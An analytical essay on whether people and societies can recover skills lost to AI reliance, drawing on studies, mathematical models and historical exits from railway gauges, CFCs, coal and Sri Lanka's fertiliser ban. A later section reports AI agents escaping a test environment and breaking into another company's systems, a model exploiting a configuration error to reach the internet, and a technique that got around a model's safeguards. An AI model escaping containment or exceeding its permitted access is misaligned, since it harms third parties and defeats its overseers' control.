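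Other evidence from colonoscopy is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

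### Students and pilots

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Students who could ask the AI model GPT-4 for anything did better during practice than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower than them in an exam where GPT-4 was not available. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

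The students were still learning the material, so the experiment mainly shows that some failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one. Someone who learned algebra years ago may need only a week of revision, not the full course a beginner needs. The researchers did not track how quickly the students caught up.

In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 airline pilots on skills they had mastered long before. The tests took place in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Between 38% and 44% of them (six or seven pilots) failed basic tasks of this kind.

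The researchers had no test results from before the pilots spent years flying with automation, so they could not measure the decline directly. Hand-flying skills may also be less durable than they looked. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann concluded in 2016 that automation erodes pilots' fine motor skills.

These studies make it likely that some people perform worse without a tool after relying on it. They also suggest that the loss depends on the skill and on how people use the tool. None of them followed people as they relearned a skill they had definitely lost.

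### Lambiotte's model

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to ask when a whole group could go back. Each person works either with AI or without it. Their skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and their work earns:

without AI: s

with AI: b

The benefit of AI, b, is the same at every skill level. Experts have a skill of 1, so AI is better than an expert only if b is above 1.

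In Lambiotte's model, people who work without AI close a fixed fraction of the gap between their skill and the maximum of 1 in each period, while those who use AI lose a fixed fraction of the skill they have. If people reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, the paper's standard rates mean that skills take roughly five weeks to adjust. In that time, an expert using AI would fall from 1 to 0.37, and a complete beginner working without it would rise from 0 to 0.63. Skills usually change more slowly in real professions, but the outcome depends on how fast they change compared with how often people reconsider. Lambiotte calls this ratio ρ (rho), and it is 0.4 here.

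People choose by imitation. Each looks at a randomly chosen colleague and, if that colleague works the other way, copies them with probability

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

Suppose an AI user earns 0.8 and someone who has recently given up AI earns 0.3. An AI user who looks at this person copies them with probability 0.3, while the person who gave up AI copies the AI user with probability 0.7. Nobody considers what they will earn later, after their skill has changed.

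In the basic version of the model, experts start using AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone has used AI for a long time, they go back to working without it only if b falls below about 0.32. Between those values, a group of experts stays expert and a group of AI users keeps using AI, which is hysteresis, as in the Dutch peatlands.

### From 0.8 to 1.1 and back

Suppose b starts at 0.8, rises to 1.1 for a long time, perhaps because AI is temporarily cheap, and then returns to 0.8.

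| Benefit of AI (b) | Earnings without AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | Experts do not adopt AI |
| 1.1 | 1 at first | AI spreads until everyone uses it, and skills fall towards 0 |
| 0.8 again | 0 at first, 1 with enough practice | A few people give up AI but soon go back |
| Below 0.32 | 0 at first, 1 with enough practice | People who give up AI persuade enough others, and the group returns |

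In the third row, everyone earns 0.8, although they would earn 1 if they had kept their skills. Someone who gives up AI needs about eight weeks of practice to earn 0.8 again. Until then, colleagues who use AI earn more, and each week this person compares earnings with one of them. Under Lambiotte's equations, people who give up AI return to it after 1.4 weeks on average, and fewer than one in a hundred last the eight weeks.

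The group returns only if each person who leaves persuades, on average, more than one other person before going back. At a benefit of 0.8, the average is about 0.37. Ten people who leave persuade about four others, who persuade one or two more, and the movement dies out. At 0.3, the average is slightly above one, so the movement grows.

The benefit has to stay at 1.1 long enough for AI to spread and skills to fade. Lambiotte simulated a similar case, in which the benefit rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and then fell back, and people occasionally chose at random instead of copying others. The group always returned to working mostly without AI after 15 weeks at 1.2, but never after 17 weeks. Random choices also brought the two thresholds closer together, from 0.32 and 1 to 0.48 and 0.82. A return to 0.8 would still leave people using AI, because they go back only if the benefit falls below 0.48.

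A subsidy could break the deadlock. Since people compare earnings, paying everyone who works without AI an extra 0.5 has the same effect on their choices as cutting b from 0.8 to 0.3. The payment is more than twice the 0.2 that each person would eventually gain from going back to working without AI. But the government could end it once most people had regained their skills, because they would then earn more without AI anyway. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, by contrast, the subsidy needed to reverse a lead grows with every sale.

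Much of this lock-in comes from the model's assumption that people do not plan ahead. At a benefit of 0.8, somebody who gave up AI and kept practising would recover the lost earnings after about 25 weeks and be better off from then on, whatever anyone else did. A sensible professional might do that, and an employer might pay for it, but a worker with weekly targets might not be able to. Lambiotte suggests adding forward-looking decisions to the model. The model's numbers are also not based on data.

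### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

In the model, slower skill loss does not change the return threshold. After long enough with AI, everyone's skill is close to 0, whether it took a month or five years to get there. Whether people return then depends on how far their skill recovers before they give up, which depends on how fast they relearn.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of forgetting does not change it. For people to return at a benefit of 0.8, they would have to relearn about nine times as fast as in the basic case. Training could therefore help, but faster training alone might not be enough.

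Even before everyone has lost their skills, faster forgetting lowers the share of AI users needed to tip a group towards full use. At a benefit of 0.6, with skills settled at the levels that match current behaviour, the tipping point is 71% if skills fade slowly, 59% at the standard speed and 48% if they fade quickly. With fast forgetting, a shorter period of cheap AI is also enough to lock people into using it.

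These results assume that AI works equally well for an expert and a beginner. If experts get more out of AI, the earnings of AI users fall as their skills fade, so working without AI looks better by comparison. Lambiotte tested this by adding part of the user's skill to the value of AI work, in a version of the model with some random choices and a small penalty when many people use the same tools. The range of b in which people could get stuck was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing, 0.14 when AI users kept 20% of the value of their skill, and 0.05 when they kept 40%.

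So a tool that rewards expertise is easier to stop using, at least in the model. The hints Bastani and colleagues gave students may be useful for a different reason, since they made the students practise by doing the work themselves.

### The "enrichment paradox"

A model from March 2026 reaches much more alarming conclusions. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, and that the loss is practically irreversible. They describe the change in human skill, H, as

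α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people delegate. The first term represents learning, at speed α, and the second represents forgetting, at speed β. Because of the small number ε, people can learn something even if they have no skill left. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others delegate.

The model's most important assumption is that people need skill to learn more skill. With the paper's standard values (0.05 for α and 0.01 for ε), somebody who has stopped delegating learns about 25 times as fast at half skill as at none. In Lambiotte's model, complete beginners improve fastest. The first assumption fits subjects like calculus, which nobody can learn without algebra, while the second fits skills like driving, where many people learn a great deal in their first few lessons. A profession with no experts left would have nobody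 to teach it, which makes slow recovery more plausible for a society than for one person.

Even so, the equation does not support the claim of near-permanent loss. Park and colleagues write that people who stop using AI altogether take about 2,000 time units to go from no skill to half skill. But their main text gives only 77.8 units for the same value of ε, and solving the equation with their standard values gives about 92. At their standard speed of forgetting, people who delegate everything would take about 146 units to fall from a skill of 0.8 to 0.01. On these numbers, recovery to half skill is quicker than the decline, and a decade of delegation would not take "centuries" to undo.

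The threshold of 0.85 also depends on choices in the simulation. The simulated people start with an average skill of 0.8. At an AI capability of 0.8 or less, their skill stays above 0.8, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.16. People in the model start to delegate largely because AI is better than they are, so a change just above their starting skill is unsurprising. In another calculation, with no random variation and a starting skill of 0.95, people keep nearly all their skill for every value of K below 1.

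### Weak evidence for a threshold

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from the studies of endoscopists, students and pilots, and from one on satellite navigation. They had only one measured decline from each, which almost any curve would fit. For example, the endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21% in relative terms over 12 weeks. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would be 36% of the original after a year. If it fell by the same amount every week, it would be 9%. If the fall was a one-off adjustment, it would still be 79%. The data are consistent with all three, as Park and colleagues partly concede.

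The navigation figure has even weaker support. The original study found that people who used satellite navigation more tended to lose more spatial memory, with a correlation of −0.68. Park and colleagues derive a 30% decline from this correlation, but a correlation measures how closely two things go together and cannot give the size of a loss. They also write that students who received hints "recovered fully", although those students had no loss to recover from.

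The paper's largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It treats the share of people with internet access as the share of mathematical work that students delegated. But a teenager with a phone may use it for homework, for games or to learn algebra from a video. Countries also changed their curricula and school populations during that period. The average score fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The paper acknowledges that the data cannot establish a cause.

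Park and colleagues placed AI on their scale by averaging its scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam, each as a share of expert performance. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1, the newest model they included, scored 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real, people would have been past it for more than three years. But passing a licensing exam is a poor measure of whether an AI system can replace a doctor, and each score is capped at 1, so the scale can show little difference between later models.

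Park and colleagues rightly call the threshold a hypothesis that comes from the model, not an established fact. Other recent models of AI and skill also have tipping points, but this adds little support for the hypothesis, because they assume similar feedback between using AI and losing skill.

### Regular practice

Park and colleagues recommend that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, such as by working without it one day in five. In their simulation with an AI capability of 0.9, skill starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.305 with this practice, compared with 0.159 without it. The final level is 92% higher with practice, but that percentage is large because 0.159 is so low, and the practice prevents less than a quarter of the loss. People need to do 40% of tasks without AI to keep skill above 0.5, which the paper treats as the level for resilience.

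Practice may still be worthwhile, because it can take little away from output. If AI makes a worker 25% more productive, working without it one day in a five-day week reduces weekly output by 4%. A hospital could check whether doctors need more practice by having them do some colonoscopies without AI and recording how many adenomas they find. The patients in those examinations would lose the benefit of AI, so a simulator or a second look with AI might be better.

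What people practise also matters. American aviation regulators already advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand when they are not busy. The simulator study suggests that pilots should spend some of that time working out where they are and what to do next, because those were the tasks they found difficult.

Lambiotte's model gives a reason to protect the people who still work without AI. One set of simulations began with 70% of people using AI, an AI benefit of 0.6 and an average skill of 0.6. If 90% of the non-users and 47% of the AI users were experts, the whole group went back to working without AI. If 50% of the non-users and 64% of the AI users were experts, everyone ended up using AI. A skilled non-user had about three times as much influence on the outcome as a skilled AI user, whose skill was fading. Surveys of how many people use AI, or of their average skill, would not show this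 difference.

To recover a skill, a society also needs teachers, training places and enough time before its loss does serious harm. Neither model includes these. A country where most doctors had lost a skill might still recover it quickly if a few hundred had kept practising and could teach the others.

To measure how individuals recover, researchers could test doctors before they start using AI, test them again after a year of use, then take the AI away from a randomly chosen half and repeat the test every month. If those doctors regained their old performance within a few months, hospitals would know roughly how long they would have to manage without AI before their doctors' skills returned. Nobody can run such an experiment on a whole society, so the best available evidence comes from places that have given up a system they relied on.

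## When societies have left a system they depended on

Societies have given up systems they relied on more often than the ratchet argument implies. In most cases, though, they moved to another system and soon depended on it just as much.

### Two overnight switches

In the early 1880s most railways in the American South had track 5 feet wide, while most in the North used 4 feet 8½ inches or something very close. To carry goods between the regions, railways had to move them to different wagons or change the wagons' wheels. Puffert notes that railways are reluctant to change their gauge unless their neighbours do so too, so they have to coordinate the change as well as pay for the work. Two lines with a lot of northern traffic, the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, changed first, in 1881 and 1885. Their rivals then risked losing business by waiting, and in February 1886 they agreed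 on a date to change their own track.

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, crews in the American South narrowed about 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern gauge for trains to run on both networks. On most lines they only had to move one rail 3 inches inwards. They had already driven many of the new spikes, and for several years the railway companies had been buying engines and wagons with wheels that workshops could move closer together.

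The railways could organise this because many of them already belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates. Their customers benefited less. The economist Daniel Gross examined freight records and found that goods moved from steamships to railways after the change, but neither prices nor total shipments changed on the routes he studied.

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway and gave the country four years to prepare. Workers replaced some 360,000 road signs, and cities bought buses with doors on the other side. Before dawn on Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept nearly all private traffic off the roads. At ten to five the remaining drivers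 stopped, crossed carefully to the right-hand side and waited until five.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967 cost about 630 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor per inhabitant. Waiting had made the job bigger, since the number of cars roughly tripled between the 1955 referendum and the switch. Road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1966 to about 1,100 in 1967, although many people had expected a wave of crashes. The fall was probably due to people driving nervously, and deaths were close to their old level again within two years.

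Neither change reduced people's dependence. Southern merchants probably relied on railways more than before, and Swedes needed their cars just as much.

### Two phase-outs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes appeared, governments agreed that rich countries would stop using them completely by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change.

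The phase-out of CFCs was easier because only a few companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont produced about a quarter of it and expected to sell the substitutes too. Members of the treaty also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by refusing to join. Outsiders could also detect violations, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 researchers reported that the level of one CFC in the air was falling too slowly, and a year later others traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, where they then fell.

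Some of the main substitutes for CFCs, called HFCs, don't harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The most common CFCs warm it even more. In 2016 governments agreed to cut back HFCs as well. The world still depends on refrigeration, but the problem HFCs cause is smaller than the one CFCs caused.

Coal generated about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after 30 September 2024, when the last coal power station closed. European pollution rules had already led owners to close some of the oldest plants. From 2013 the government added its own tax on carbon, which reached £18 a tonne in 2015. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4. The tax therefore added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only £7 to one from gas. In 2015 ministers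 announced that they planned to end coal power by 2025, which gave owners little reason to spend money on old plants.

Britain already had many gas plants and was building wind farms quickly. It also had few miners left to object, since its last deep coal mine closed in 2015. When Europe feared a gas shortage in the winter of 2022, the government paid for several coal units to stay on standby, which was possible only because their owners had not yet demolished them.

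The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* names Britain among the countries where investment in gas could keep fossil fuels in use until mid-century or beyond. Its main example is Ontario, which has built or contracted more than 9,000 megawatts of gas power since 2006, much of which should last 30 years. Britain left coal but still needs a lot of gas, so it has only partly escaped carbon lock-in.

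### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka tried to give up synthetic farm chemicals with far too little to replace them. In his 2019 election campaign, Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In the spring of 2021, as president, he abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. He gave health as the reason, but the country was also running short of foreign currency to pay for them.

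Farmers suddenly needed another source of nitrogen. Urea, the most common synthetic fertiliser, is 46% nitrogen, while compost might contain 1.5%. A hectare of rice that needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen can get it from 217 kilograms of urea or almost 7 tonnes of compost, but compost releases much of its nitrogen only in later seasons. Nobody in the country made compost on that scale. The government ordered organic fertiliser from China, but refused the shipment after its laboratories reported harmful bacteria in samples.

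The first rice harvest after the ban was about normal because many farmers still had fertiliser in store, so in September 2021 the policy could have looked like a success. The next main harvest, in early 2022, was about 1.9 million tonnes, down from about 3.1 million a year earlier. The government had lifted the ban in November 2021, too late for much of that crop. Production of tea, a major source of export income, fell by about 16% in 2022.

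The fertiliser ban did not cause all of these losses. Farmers also lacked pesticides, so weeds and insects probably took part of the crop. The second rice harvest of 2022 was about 30% smaller than a year earlier, even though the ban was over. By then the state had stopped paying its foreign debts, fuel was scarce and the world price of fertiliser had soared, so many farmers could not afford fertiliser. The main harvest of early 2022 is therefore the best measure of the ban's effect, but it also reflects the lack of pesticides.

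The total rice harvest recovered to about 4.5 million tonnes in 2023, up from 3.4 million in 2022 but still below the 2021 harvest of a little over 5 million. Farmers had gone back to synthetic fertiliser, and the country depended on it as before.

### The US Navy's sextants

The US Navy brought back celestial navigation without giving up satellite navigation. Sailors used to find their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon with a sextant. The Naval Academy stopped teaching this around 2000 because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed teaching it in 2015, as the Navy worried that enemies could jam satellite signals or hack a ship's computers.

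The Navy could still find teachers and textbooks because the academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. The first naval students got only about three hours of lessons. Even a skilled navigator with a sextant needs a clear sky and may be a mile or two out, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a narrow harbour in fog.

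Ships use satellites as much as ever, but they depend on them a little less because losing the signal would do less harm. Pendleton and colleagues want similar safeguards for AI in infrastructure, and the approach fits Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to undo. But three hours of lessons are not enough to train a navigator, so how well crews can navigate without satellites depends on how much they practice at sea.

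### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered to far fewer customers, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. Late in the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the shutdown affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

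The government acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the technique to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that policy experts reacted with disbelief. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its own model as dangerous.

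Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 19 days. They could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or switch to rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that software which called Fable 5 automatically might stop working. It advised companies to reroute those requests after checking that their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the replacement. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers moved to Opus 4.8, switched to a competitor or waited.

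The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce. The model came back with stricter safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that it had become worse at programming and refused to answer basic questions about biology.

This was a weak test of how much people depend on AI. Nobody can reorganise a company around a new model in three days, and the models customers had used on 8 June still worked on 13 June. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a day without AI, 118 with Opus 4.8 and 120 with Fable 5. If it loses Fable 5, its output falls by 2 units a day. If it lost all AI, its output would fall by 20, or more if it had dismissed the people who used to do the work. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience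 risk*, an opinion piece by a director at the software company Origina, claims that many organisations lost a critical capability overnight, but it gives no figures.

Good substitutes for AI models kept appearing. In July, Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol left Anthropic little choice.

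The suspension is better evidence about command. The American government had the authority, and Anthropic the technical means, to withdraw a leading AI model worldwide in one evening. Anthropic's customers had neither, and they had no say in the order that cut them off. This was true of British and Japanese companies, and also of American customers, whom the government had not meant to exclude.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

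AI developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

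OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. According to Fortune (2026), customers noticed little because work on customer products continued. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If that happens, the company will need AI to keep its AI under control, a small example of a solution that deepens dependence.

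OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

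OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic's pause had not ended by early December. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training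 a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, although Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining takes up staff time. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety work and that more than 100 other employees are following, while smaller research projects continue. Anthropic may also lose ground to competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

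Outsiders have little way to check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

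These pauses, like the halts on new data centres in New York and Texas, held back only things that customers did not yet have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What made exit possible

| Case | Substitute | Coordinator | Preparation | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railways, 1886 | A gauge close to the northern one | Railway cartel | Months, plus years of buying convertible equipment | Labour and altered wheels | Switched in two days, still needed railways |
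| Sweden, 1967 | Driving on the right | The state | Four years | About 630 million kronor | Switched in one night, still needed cars |
| CFCs | HFCs and other chemicals | Governments, through a treaty | Nine years in rich countries | New equipment, plus aid for poorer countries | Left CFCs, then had to cut HFCs |
| British coal power | Gas, wind and imported electricity | The state | Nine years from the announcement | Carbon tax and new power plants | Left coal, still needed gas |
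| Sri Lankan fertiliser | Too little compost | The state | Almost none | More than a third of a main rice harvest | Went back within a year |
| US Navy navigation | Sextants alongside satellites | The Navy | No deadline | A few hours of lessons per student | A limited fallback |
| Fable 5 | Older and rival AI models | US government and Anthropic | Hours | No public total | Access returned after 19 days |

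A substitute that works at full scale seems to matter most. Sri Lanka lacked one, but it also lacked time and money, so its failure alone cannot show which of these it needed most. When Fable 5 was suspended, customers also had no time to prepare, but they had Opus 4.8, and no great harm seems to have followed. Time to prepare may therefore matter mainly because people can use it to build a substitute. Denmark, for example, had decades to halve its nitrogen surplus.

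But Anthropic's customers replaced one AI model with another. A society that wanted to leave AI altogether would have to rely on trained people and simpler software, or leave some work undone. It would probably need years to prepare, as Sweden and Britain did.

A change that works only if everyone makes it together requires someone who can get everyone to take part. Australia's colonies built railways to three main gauges and had no common authority to choose one. Passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962, more than sixty years after the colonies united. Cotton farmers who wanted to adopt integrated pest management faced a similar problem when their neighbours kept spraying. Agreements also hold better when cheating can be detected. Scientists could detect banned CFCs in the air, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it has delayed a training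 run.

The people who bear the cost also have to accept it. In 2018 the French government planned to raise its tax on motor fuel, with too little help for people in small towns and the countryside who had no practical alternative to driving. After weeks of protests by the "yellow vests", the government cancelled the increase. It had the legal authority and a working tax system, but it could not bear the political consequences. Poorer countries might also have resisted the treaty on CFCs if nobody had helped them pay to comply.

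A cheaper alternative may not displace an old system that has powerful owners. The World Resources Institute reports that when wind and solar power upset the electricity markets in Germany and Britain, energy companies and grid operators held back new renewables and favoured existing power stations. It recommends that governments also shrink the old system, for example by banning it, taxing its carbon, ending its subsidies or giving its owners fewer seats on advisory boards. Manufacturers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors without any such policy. Governments probably need these policies only where old equipment is cheap to keep running or its owners have political influence.

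Finally, some people have to remember how to do the work. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost an extra 69 million dollars, but the country still had its old warheads in the meantime. A hospital whose doctors could no longer work without AI could not wait that long, because it would have patients to treat the next morning.
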